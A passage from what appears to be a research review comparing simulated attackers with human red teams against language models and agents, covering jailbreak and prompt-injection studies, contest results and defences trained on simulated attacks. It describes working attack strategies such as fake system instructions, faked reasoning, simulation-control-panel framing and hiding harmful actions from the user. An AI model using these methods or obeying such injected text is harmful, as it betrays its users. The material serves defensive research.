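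Training models to play users has had mixed results. *UserProxyBench* (2026) cites work in which such models were more human-like than ordinary assistants. Zhou and colleagues tested four of them, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2, partly because they had trouble following complicated instructions. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. *UserProxyBench* also describes simulated users who reveal information too early, invent facts or stop too soon, any of which can change a test's result without anyone noticing.

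Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, made a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was GPT-4o. They chose 18 retail tasks, three for each possible number of successes in five trial runs with a simulated customer, so the simulated success rate was 50% overall. With American participants it was 45.2%, which is reasonably close. For individual levels of difficulty, however, the simulation was far off. The agent had failed every trial run of the hardest tasks, but it completed 31% of them with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it managed only 39%. (Some of this is chance, because tasks that fail five times in a row have often been unlucky.)

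The simulation also matched some people better than others. For White speakers of Standard American English, the simulated success rates were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among adults under 35, the error was 13.0 points for White speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. Seshadri and colleagues removed all signs of identity from the instructions, so these figures describe the character a model plays by default. They don't show whether a persona would make the simulation more accurate or just add a stereotype.

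### Sounding like a novice

When GPT-4o played a customer, it expressed doubt twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. This shows that a model can sound unsure when it isn't. A persona can similarly change a model's tone without changing its abilities. For example, a model playing a fifteen-year-old might misspell half the words in a message to the bookshop and still invent a cover story that no fifteen-year-old would think of.

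*Conditional Endorsement* uses results from an OECD survey of adult skills to describe people with different abilities, then has a model evaluate Canada's national AI strategy as each person. This may be adequate for simulating opinions, but a model told to write attacks as someone who reads poorly can still use everything it learned in training, including other people's jailbreaks.

PersonaTeaming's ordinary-user personas succeeded less often than its expert personas, but possibly only because their descriptions contained less advice on how to attack. A convincing simulated novice would also make a novice's mistakes, such as pasting in an old template that makes a refusal more likely, and would need about as many attempts as real beginners do.

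In network security, the differences between beginners and experts are easier to specify. *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (Moskal, Laney and colleagues, 2023) describes low-skilled intruders who run ready-made scripts, copy commands from tutorials in quick succession and make little effort to hide. It also describes highly skilled groups that write their own tools, prepare for months and move slowly to avoid notice. These are general descriptions, not measurements, but a program could allow or forbid nearly all of the actions they include.

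The same paper shows why describing a beginner isn't enough. When Moskal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 scan results from a test machine, it summarized them correctly and supplied working commands for breaking in. Even in 2023, a model playing someone who copies commands without understanding them would have had to act as if it lacked that knowledge. Real beginners can also now ask such a model for help, so a realistic novice in 2026 may be more capable than the old stereotype.

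Security testers have long imitated particular intruders through a practice called adversary emulation. Many use Caldera, a program with a library of more than 1,700 attack actions, and ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that real intruders use. Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025), in *Bounty Hunter*, present an addition to Caldera that plans an attack by itself. It works roughly as follows:

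1. The user sets a goal, such as copying confidential files, and supplies the actions that the simulated intruder may use.
2. Each action has conditions and effects. Copying a file, for example, requires having found it first. The program uses these to work out which actions lead towards the goal.
3. The program calculates a reward for each available action. The reward can depend on how easily a defender would notice the action, which makes the intruder stealthy or careless.
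4. It chooses an action partly at random, with a preference for higher rewards, then looks at the result and chooses again.

Here the intruder's skill doesn't depend on acting, because the intruder can't use an advanced tool it lacks, whatever information the planning program contains. Testers can also restrict the program to methods that a real group used in a known campaign, which bases the simulation on evidence. The random choices vary the intruder's route, so defenders can't just memorize it. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues criticize planners based on language models for favouring certain attacks, such as guessing passwords by brute force, a narrowing similar to that of jailbreak attackers.

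A red team for chatbots could borrow this approach. PCAP's strategy cards already restrict what each persona may try, but the program assigns them at random. A tester could instead give a novice persona one common strategy, five attempts and no access to the judge's score, with each limit taken from records of real beginners. This would make the novice's behaviour much more realistic, though not fully so, because a strong model may use its one strategy far better than a beginner could.

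### Playing an expert

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) show how much the attacker model matters when the methods stay the same. They gave 22 attacker models the same four methods, including PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first removed the attackers' safety training to prevent refusals. ASR here is the share of 50 HarmBench goals achieved within 25 attempts, using the best method for each pair. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

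More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rose almost in a straight line with their test scores. More capable targets were harder to beat. For most targets, success depended on the gap between the two models. If *a* and *t* are the test scores of the attacker and the target, as fractions between 0 and 1, then:

gap = ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* ÷ (1 − *t*))

predicted ASR = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(0.79 − 1.73 × gap))

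The two numbers in the second formula come from the median curve over the targets. For a target that scores 0.80, the formula gives:

| Attacker's test score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% |
| 0.62 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 31% |
| 0.898 | 64% |

The strongest attacker in the experiment scored about 0.62, and Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human expert would score 0.898. Suppose a tester tells the 0.62 model to play an expert with twenty years of experience. If success depends on the model rather than the persona, the attacker will reach 9% of the goals, while a real expert would reach 64%. The tester would then conclude that the target is much safer from experts than it is. Panfilov and colleagues didn't test personas. A persona that contains good strategies could close part of the gap, but one that only lists qualifications probably wouldn't.

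They use the same curve to predict that human attackers will become less successful as targets improve. That forecast is less reliable than the comparison between models because it treats a person's skill as a score on an academic test. People also learn from one attack to the next and use methods beyond these four. Even among the models, attack success correlated more closely with scores in social sciences such as psychology than with scores in science and mathematics. This fits the idea that attacking a chatbot depends partly on persuasion, but the evidence is only suggestive because stronger models do better on nearly every test.

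Success depends on more than the general capability of the attacker and the target. Four early Llama models were much harder to beat than their scores would predict, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. Attackers can also improve without becoming more knowledgeable. AdvGRPO training increased a 14-billion-parameter attacker's single-message success by about as much as this curve predicts for a rise in test score from 0.62 to 0.88. The comparison is loose because the AdvGRPO experiment used different goals and only one message per goal. Still, a small model with the right training may simulate an expert better than a larger model given an impressive persona.

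The strongest models of December 2026 are far more capable than any attacker in Panfilov and colleagues' experiment, so their difficulty may increasingly be in playing less capable people. Their skill at attacking will still depend on what they have practised. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learned by self-play on a very large scale, and that OpenAI used to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to attack. It had practised multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks that ask for forbidden content less than other attacks, such as prompt injections. It may therefore be expert in some kinds of attack and mediocre in others, as human specialists often are, so a tester would have to measure its skill at each kind separately.

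## Human red teams and automated attackers on the same targets

The most direct way to find out how closely automated attackers resemble people is to have both attack the same target. Several studies do this, mostly to learn which succeeds more often. None of their automated attackers imitates a particular person, so these studies can't show what a persona adds. But they do show how automated attackers without personas differ from people, at least in how often they succeed.

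### Professionals against the attacks of 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared professional red teamers with six automated attacks on the same 240 HarmBench goals. The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, each with a different defence. Up to three people tried each goal, for at most 30 minutes each and without seeing one another's work. They used a chat window and could send as many messages as they liked. The automated attacks, including PAIR, were single-turn and ran on their default settings. Two of them could use the target's internal calculations, which the people couldn't see.

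ASR in the table is the share of goals achieved. In the second row, a goal counts as achieved if any of the six automated attacks achieved it.

| | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Any automated attack | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| PAIR alone | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0% |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, which may have used different settings. On the other three defences, human red teams outperformed automated attackers by 20 to 65 percentage points.

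The human and automated attacks differed in several ways, so the table can't show why people did better. Being able to send several messages probably helped, since about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one. People also adapted to each defence. One red teamer had relied on a trick called Opposite Day against CYGNET, found LAT almost immune to it, and switched to asking for a particular tone. The automated attacks had no such opportunity to adapt to each defence's weaknesses. Nearly all the people had tested at least three leading models before release, so they represent professionals rather than attackers in general.

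The automated results also poorly predicted which defence people would find harder. CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attack, but people broke it more often. Li and colleagues also found that harassment and bullying goals were harder for automated attacks than for people. They warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison, partly because human testing cost far more. The study compares the success of people and automated attacks but labels tactics only for people.

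Some automated attackers now work over multiple turns, which removes one of the human advantages. Li and colleagues tested neither Crescendo, whose code wasn't yet available, nor X-Teaming, which came later. X-Teaming has a high success rate on HarmBench, but that was measured on different targets with a different judge, so it doesn't show whether such attackers have caught up with people.

RR allows a rough comparison of earlier and later attacks. It is a form of circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked the same kind of defence with a model trained by GRPO. It succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench goals they tested, and they checked the successes by hand. The attacker had an advantage over people in a chat window, because its score included the probability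 the target assigned to the desired answer. Still, the result suggests that humans led in 2024 largely because the automated attackers were weak. The attacker also didn't need a long conversation. One of its successful messages, against another defence, sets the request in a spy thriller, much like the disguise that AdvGRPO's attackers learned.

### A contest beside a search

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants and compared it with an automated search. Both used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles a user's messages, files and travel bookings. The attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in, for example, a calendar entry to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for.

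The search keeps its earlier attacks in a grid sorted by length and diversity, similar to Rainbow Teaming's. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes new attacks based on these, guided by a critic model's scores. The search runs for at most 800 queries.

The human contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, which combined various defences with 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. At least one person broke each scenario. The search broke 20 (69%), so only people broke the other nine.

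This result is less decisive than it sounds because it compares many contestants with a single automated run. If each of 100 contestants had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance of at least one success would be 99.4%. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and expect several independent searches to do much better than one.

They also compare the search with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. So the search was roughly as good as a strong, persistent contestant. Even this comparison is imprecise, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

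The 100% figure appears to conflict with an appendix that lists success rates of 0.0% for a few combinations of model and defence, including GPT-5 with a detector called Protect AI. These combinations may not be among the 29, or the rates may reflect the contest's stricter scoring rule, which required an attack to let the agent finish the user's task as well. That requirement does not apply to the main comparison.

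Nasr and colleagues explain that the average contestant is a misleading basis for comparison, because a public contest attracts beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly. Comparing by number of attempts is also misleading, since a program can send hundreds of messages while a person thinks about one. In their own results, the share of human submissions that worked was higher with the defence than without it for 17 of 30 combinations of model and defence. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or because contestants used messages on one that had already worked on the other. It is more likely than the defences having made the models weaker.

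The contest's scoring also makes raw totals hard to interpret. Contestants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text the agent should trust, and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. But shorter attacks earned more points, so some of these are probably trimmed versions of others. The automated search succeeded at least 95% of the time against both defences on three of four models. On GPT-5 Mini, its success rates were 47% and 69%.

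Nasr and colleagues compare how well human and automated attackers succeed, but not the strategies they use. They looked through the search's attacks, which used encodings, foreign languages, unusual formats and fake system logs, and noticed no completely new strategy. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user. They don't report how often contestants used the same ideas.

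### Scripts and agents on the same puzzles

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about which attackers do better. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, Dreadnode's website of security puzzles. In the 30 puzzles they studied, the user typically has to make a language model reveal a hidden string. Users who automated at least part of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

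Automation here usually means that a person wrote a program to send messages. In one case, a chatbot was guarding a table in a film database. A user's script tried variations on the query until a misspelt table name got past the chatbot on the 614th attempt. A person had chosen the approach, and the script handled the repetition. More than half of the automated cases also included manual sessions. The 69.5% figure therefore describes people using tools, and the study doesn't test simulated attackers.

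Even as a test of tools, the comparison has a serious weakness, because users chose whether to automate. People who can write a script and care enough to do so are probably better at these puzzles anyway, which would raise the automated success rate. But they have most reason to automate when they have already failed to solve a puzzle by hand, which would lower it. Without random assignment, we can't tell how far these two effects cancel out.

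The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to the problem. They first labelled any session with over 1,000 requests as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual. In the final data, automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. If every attempt had a 1% chance of working, a session of 8 attempts would succeed about 8% of the time and a session of 472 about 99% of the time. The difference in the number of attempts could easily explain the observed gap by itself.

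Manual solutions were usually faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. The paper reports that they were 5.2 times faster, but the ratio of its medians is nearly eight. The gap partly reflects the choice of method, because people are less likely to write a script for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on Crucible's puzzles. Each model received the same description and starter code as a human user, and usually had ten runs at each of 70 puzzles, with up to 100 steps per run. Because these agents plan their own attacks, they are much closer to simulated attackers than a user's script is. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, solved 43 of the puzzles.

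For 27 of the puzzles, Dawson and colleagues list human results next to those of the models. This allows a rough comparison of which weaknesses each side finds:

| Puzzle | People who solved it | Models that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| extractor2 | 99 of 444 | none |
| brig1 | 5 of 90 | none |
| brig2 | 2 of 39 | none |
| turtle | 4 of 69 | three, each in one run out of ten |
| puppeteer1 | 117 of 146 | nearly all |

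Extractor2 was much easier than turtle for people but harder for the models. A target that is hard for an attacker model therefore isn't necessarily hard for people. This is evidence that models don't reproduce how difficult targets are for people, although it comes from a few puzzles and old models.

None of the 27 puzzles was solved only by models, but Crucible's designers wrote the puzzles for people and had people verify them, so a weakness that only a machine could find was unlikely to become a puzzle. Dawson and colleagues also report that models took minutes where people took hours or days. If they measured time as Mulla and colleagues did, from the first attempt to the solution, the human times include breaks such as sleep and weekends.

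### Contests without a machine entry

The largest human contests come from Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh that tests models for AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models for a share of $171,800. About 62,000 attempts succeeded. Common strategies included fake system instructions, text that imitated the model's own reasoning, and claims that a new session had begun.

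Automated attackers also often impersonate system instructions. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against defences that had learned from known attacks, most of its successes came from this strategy. People and machines evidently share some strategies, but the two papers used different targets, and neither breaks down its attacks by strategy in a way that allows a comparison.

A later contest is better suited to such a comparison. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, not counting duplicates, against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, hide this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

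Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, with an average of about four per attempt. Faked reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, followed by telling the agent to switch off its critical thinking, at 4.1%. They caution that one person could repeat a single strategy many times, which distorts both how common each strategy appears and the success rates.

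A few people had an outsized influence on the results. The most widely effective attack template told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel. Versions of it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 versions came from one person. A model that perfectly simulated the typical contestant would miss this attack, so it would be a poor substitute for the contest, which is valuable to developers largely because a few people think of such attacks.

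Neither of these papers tests an automated attacker on the same scenarios. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest has continued, with rounds through August 2026, so automated attacks could be compared with a growing number of recent human ones.

These attacks may represent a narrower group of people over time. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a $300,000 round that began in October. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

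The distinction between human and automated attacks is also becoming less clear. As early as 2024, one of Li and colleagues' red teamers used a second chatbot to write fake scholarly articles that helped persuade the target. Gray Swan's rules require a person to operate each agent under test, but that person could still have a language model write the attack.

### Newer models, and pooled results

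*Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence that shows untrusted text to the agent as an image. Human and automated attackers worked on the same tasks in AgentDojo's simulated bank. Seven expert red teamers spent 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 attacks. Of these, 386 worked on at least one model, so each success cost about $52.

The study then pools the human and automated attacks and counts a banking task as broken if any of them works. This suits a stress test, but a pooled score can't show whether people and the program found the same weaknesses. If each breaks 20 tasks, the pooled score could be anything from 20 (all the same tasks) to 40 (no tasks in common).

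*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compares several language models as attackers against Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest current models. All of them used the same fixed database of strategies. Gemini 4 Argon was itself one of the attackers, and it did better than weaker models at making the harmful action look necessary for the user's task and at wording the instruction so that it didn't arouse suspicion. Since the weaker models had the same strategies, matching people's strategies wouldn't be enough to match their skill.

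There is therefore little direct evidence about which failures human red teams and automated attackers each find. The AgentDojo scenarios and the Crucible puzzles both include weaknesses that only people found, but in both cases many people competed with a few programs. None of these studies labels the strategies that people and programs used on the same targets and compares how often each group used them.

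### How to run a fair comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on the goals, the definition of success and the conditions of the attack. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the study measures them accurately. For example, it would be misleading to compare one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. Comparing the 100% in Nasr and colleagues' contest with the 69% has a similar problem, because the first is the chance that any of up to several hundred people succeeds and the second is the chance that one search does.

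Instructions have to match as well. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They found that people usually receive an objective and often a list of things they must not do, whereas attacker models usually receive a role and often a statement that ethical limits don't apply. They also ran 22,500 attacks on five models using the same attacker model, changing only its instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm. Some of the apparent difference between people and machines could therefore come from their instructions.

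The bookshop could run a fairer test. It picks 20 novels and three versions of its chatbot, which makes 60 targets. It then recruits 120 people: 40 beginners, 40 experienced amateurs and 40 professionals. The shop uses a short practice task to check that they belong in those groups, then randomly divides each group into halves A and B.

1. Each person in half A gives an interview, and the shop builds one simulated attacker from it. This makes 60 simulated attackers for 60 people, so a crowd never competes with a single run.
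2. The shop assigns six targets at random to each person, and gives each simulated attacker the same six as its human counterpart. Nobody can avoid the hard ones.
3. People and models get the same instructions and up to 20 messages per target. If people can't see the judge's score, the models can't either.
4. The same reviewers judge all the answers, without knowing who wrote the attacks.
5. Two other people label the strategies, also without knowing the source. The shop corrects spelling and formatting first, because typing errors could give the people away. The labellers also guess who wrote each attack, and if they are often right, the labelling wasn't really blind.

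At up to half an hour per target, the human part would take at most 360 hours. Even if everyone cost as much per hour as the experts in *Render Before Reading*, this would come to about $50,000.

The shop should report success after each number of messages for each skill group. It should also record time and cost, since a method that needs few messages may still cost a lot. A second round should let everyone stop whenever they like, because a test with a fixed budget can't show whether the simulated beginners give up as soon as real ones do.

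Half B is there to show how much two groups of people differ from each other. Suppose the test gives these invented results:

| | Targets broken (of 60) | Also broken by half A | Not broken by half A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, half A | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| People, half B | 31 | 25 | 6 |
| Simulated attackers | 40 | 22 | 18 |

The simulated attackers missed eight of the 30 weaknesses that half A found, and half B missed five, so most of the eight might be ordinary variation between groups. The simulated attackers also found 18 weaknesses that half A didn't, while half B found only six, which is stronger evidence that they differ from the human testers. Finding so many more weaknesses would make them a better red team than half B but a less faithful simulation of half A. The shop can compare strategies in the same way, by checking whether the simulated attackers' mix of strategies is further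 from half A's than half B's is.

The shop can test each persona by comparing the simulated attacker's messages with those of the person it is based on, and with those of another person of similar skill who attacked the same target. If the messages are no closer to the first person's than to the second's, the interview has added nothing specific to the first, however convincing the persona sounds.

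## Whether defences trained on simulated attacks stop human ones

Another, indirect way to compare simulated attackers with people is to train a defence on simulated attacks and test it on human ones. Suppose the bookshop trains its chatbot to refuse 1,000 simulated requests for an ending, then tests it on the real attempts in its logs. If fewer of the real attempts now succeed, the simulated requests probably had something in common with them. If the chatbot refuses every simulated copy editor but still reveals endings to angry real customers, the simulation probably missed what customers do.

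Either conclusion could be wrong. A chatbot that refuses to discuss plots at all will stop every customer, however unrealistic the training attacks were, so the shop also has to test it on harmless questions. And a small or badly trained model may learn little even from perfectly realistic attacks. To allow for this, the shop can train a second copy in the same way on real attempts, keep other real attempts for the test, and calculate:

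share of the human benefit = improvement from simulated attacks ÷ improvement from human attacks

If training on simulated attacks lowers the success rate of customers' attacks from 20% to 12%, and training on real ones lowers it from 20% to 4%, the simulation provides half the benefit. Without the second copy of the model, trained on real attacks, the shop can't tell whether 12% is a good result.

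### Defenders that train against a changing attacker

AdvGRPO, whose attacker learned to write thrillers, can also train the target. The two models take turns, each learning for ten steps while the other stays fixed. The target earns rewards for withholding harmful material and for answering harmless requests well. AdvGame, introduced by Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trains both models at once. Its judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. The comparison also includes Self-RedTeam, the self-play method of Liu and colleagues.

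The table shows ASR, the percentage of test prompts that drew a harmful answer, before and after training. The targets are Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from 2024. Only the DAN test consists of jailbreaks that people wrote and posted online. A language model wrote the WildJailbreak prompts, using tactics from the human chats in *WildTeaming at Scale*.

| Defence | Target | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
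|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Qwen | 18.8 → 8.1 | 85.9 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 25.7 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Qwen | 18.8 → 4.7 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 39.3 → 24.0 |
| Self-RedTeam | Qwen | 31.6 → 16.8 | 69.6 → 41.1 | 36.3 → 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | Llama | 25.0 → 14.9 | 58.6 → 11.5 | 49.3 → 32.3 |
| AdvGame | Qwen | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 |
| AdvGame | Llama | 25.0 → 7.4 | 58.6 → 6.4 | 49.3 → 42.0 |

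In every row, the attack success rate falls proportionally least on DAN. With the 14-billion-parameter attacker, AdvGRPO cut the rate by three quarters on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but by only two fifths on DAN. The most extreme case is AdvGame's Llama defender, against which the success rate of Tree of Attacks with Pruning fell from 49.0% to 12.8%, while the old human templates worked almost as well as before.

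With Qwen, AdvGame did better than AdvGRPO on both WildJailbreak and DAN. The exact gap is uncertain, because the two teams used different judges and got different scores even for the untrained model. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the AdvGame figures from the other paper instead of testing that defender themselves.

They suggest that their attacker's narrow range of framings may explain the weak result on DAN. This is plausible because a defender trained mostly on thrillers has had little training on other disguises. The difference between their two attackers also fits this explanation. The larger one improved the defender by ten points on WildJailbreak but by less than two on DAN, as expected if it had mainly learned to write better thrillers. However, across three runs of a shorter version of the training, the DAN results had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so a two-point difference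 could easily be chance.

Self-RedTeam's attacker used more strategies than one trained against a fixed target, but its Qwen defender showed no improvement on DAN. Its Llama defender did better on DAN than AdvGame's Llama defender.

The training method may matter as much as the attacks. Paulus and colleagues changed one part of AdvGame at a time, with Qwen as the target:

| Version of AdvGame | ASR on DAN |
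|---|---|
| Full method | 10.3% |
| Attacker that never learns to jailbreak | 15.0% |
| Judge that scores each answer separately | 20.7% |
| No averaging over recent versions of the models | 25.0% |
| GRPO as the training algorithm | 31.7% |

Switching to GRPO made the defender worse by 21 points, more than the 14-point gap between AdvGame and AdvGRPO. Even training against an attacker that had only learned to write in the right format produced a fairly good defender. Some of these changes also affected how the attacker learned, so they may have altered the attacks. To isolate the effect of narrow attacks, an experiment would have to keep the defender's training the same and vary only the range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose adding varied jailbreaks from outside sources to training, but they haven't tried it.

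Training against an attacker that keeps changing seems to help. In the table, attacks succeeded more often against the defender whose training attacker never learned to jailbreak than against the full method's defender. Liu and colleagues report that self-play improved safety by 17.33% compared with training a defender on fixed attacks. But both results compare two kinds of simulated attack, so they can't show how either kind compares with human attacks.

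### Training on 300 persona attacks

Morasso and colleagues used their persona attacks to build a defence that needed far fewer resources. They took 300 successful PCAP prompts, six for each of 50 goals, and trained adapters (small sets of additional weights) to make three models refuse them. Each refusal named the goal and the strategies, so that the model would learn to recognize a type of attack and not just its wording.

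They then tested the models on 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 400 ordinary requests from the Dolly dataset. Their main measure was recall, the share of harmful prompts that a model rejects. They write that recall rose from 0.26–0.36 to 0.96–1.00. Their detailed results agree for Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B, but Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.86. Granite's mistaken refusals of ordinary requests rose from 8 to 26, and Qwen's from 6 to 17.

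The low starting point may exaggerate the improvement. Before training, Llama rejected 27% of the harmful prompts. Yet when Paulus and colleagues tested the same model on HarmBench, it gave harmful answers to 15% of the plain requests and 25% of those with an automated attack. Llama may therefore have given harmless answers to many of the prompts it didn't reject. If so, part of the increase in recall comes from teaching the model to refuse more explicitly.

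Neither half of the test contains attacks by the doctors, students or criminals that PCAP simulates. HarmBench is a standard list, and the Dolly requests aren't attacks. Dolly also lacks harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, the kind an overcautious model is most likely to refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues included such requests, and the defender trained against their larger attacker still answered 89% of them, down from 99%.

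Morasso and colleagues also attacked the trained models with a second round of PCAP. The table shows the percentage of goals achieved before and after training.

| Attacker model | Granite 3.3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 75.9 | 100 → 97.0 | 90.7 → 14.0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 100 → 33.7 | 100 → 100 | 48.7 → 8.0 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 100 → 51.1 | 100 → 97.3 | 61.3 → 31.3 |

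Qwen and Granite became much harder to attack, although the strongest attacker still achieved three quarters of its goals against Granite. The attackers achieved nearly every goal against Llama, even though training cut the 70B attacker's successful messages from about 26 per 100 queries to about 4. PCAP can send hundreds of messages, so it could make up for the lower success rate by sending more. A recall of 0.86 on fixed prompts therefore gave little protection against a persistent attacker.

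Samvelyan and colleagues ran a similar check two years earlier. After they trained Llama 2-chat 7B on prompts from Rainbow Teaming, the attack success rate of a new Rainbow Teaming search fell from 92% to 39%. In both studies, the same method generated the training data and the second round of attacks. A defence could therefore pass by learning to stop the kinds of attack that method tends to produce, even if human attackers don't use them.

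### Old jailbreaks and live attackers

A low score on DAN isn't good evidence that a defence stops human attackers either. Paulus and colleagues ran the DAN test on RR and LAT, two of the defences that Li and colleagues' professional red teamers attacked. Only 1% of the prompts worked against RR and none against LAT, but the professionals had achieved 52% of their goals against RR and 75% against LAT. If the two studies used the same versions of these defences, as seems likely, results on these old jailbreaks were almost no indication of what skilled people could do.

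DAN prompts are also easy to recognize, since they tend to be long and follow well-known templates. A model can stop them by refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak. A defence called LifelongSA let through fewer than 1% of the DAN prompts, but it answered only 11% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama with the GRPO version of AdvGame, its ASR on DAN fell to 0.3%, and it answered only 46% of those harmless requests.

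The templates have been public since 2022 and 2023, so developers may already have trained their models to refuse them. A good score could then be due mostly to that earlier training rather than to the simulated attacks. Comparing the model before and after training on the simulated attacks partly solves this problem, but the new training could also strengthen or weaken what the model had already learned about DAN.

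Having people write new attacks against the finished defence is a better test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty programme that invited outsiders to attack filters built using synthetic data and automated red teaming. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports a similar test of whether a model keeps following its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. Over several attempts, 127 paid red teamers refined their attacks on GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% after training, and 7.1% when the trained model also served as a monitor that checked the answers. Their success rate fell even though they made 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original.

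This is a large improvement against people who could adapt, although the tasks came from the *IH-Challenge* dataset, which may have favoured the trained model. The test also measures the benefit of the training as a whole, without a copy of GPT-5-Mini trained on human attacks for comparison, so it can't show whether simulated attacks could adequately replace human ones.

The source of the test attacks also matters for newer systems. OpenAI tests models hardened by its GPT-Red attacker on both human-written and model-written attacks. *GPT-Red* acknowledges in its appendix that the model-written attacks are closer to those used in training, so an average over both kinds could hide a weakness against human-written attacks.

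### Combining human and simulated attacks

In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) compared human data, synthetic data and a mixture of the two. For the synthetic data, they trained a model to hide harmful requests in innocent settings, then made six variants of it. They trained each variant to write prompts whose embeddings differed from those of earlier ones. The human data came from Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations that people had rated.

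Combining the human and synthetic data worked very well in some cases. GPTFuzzer, an automated attack that modifies existing jailbreak templates, succeeded 100% of the time when Qwen2.5 was trained on the human data, 90% when it was trained on the synthetic data, and only 10% when it was trained on both. The larger amount of data doesn't explain the drop, because adding the same number of reworded requests to the human data instead left the rate at 94%.

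Mixing the human and synthetic data didn't always help. After Llama 3.2 was trained on the human data, another automated attack, ReNeLLM, succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 68% after training on the synthetic data and 72% after training on both. The experiment shows that the two sources can complement each other, but it doesn't measure protection against people because all the test attacks were automated.

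*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), an older study, comes closer to the comparison the bookshop needs. The target model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question about it. The human adversaries are crowdworkers who write questions to trick such models into a wrong answer, so nobody asks for anything harmful.

The researchers trained a generator partly on the crowdworkers' trick questions and had it write many more. They then trained the target on different sets of questions. The table gives the target's F1 score, which measures from 0 to 100 how much its answers overlap with the correct ones. Each column is a set of questions people wrote to fool a particular older model, and the last row is calculated with the bookshop's formula.

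| Training questions | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
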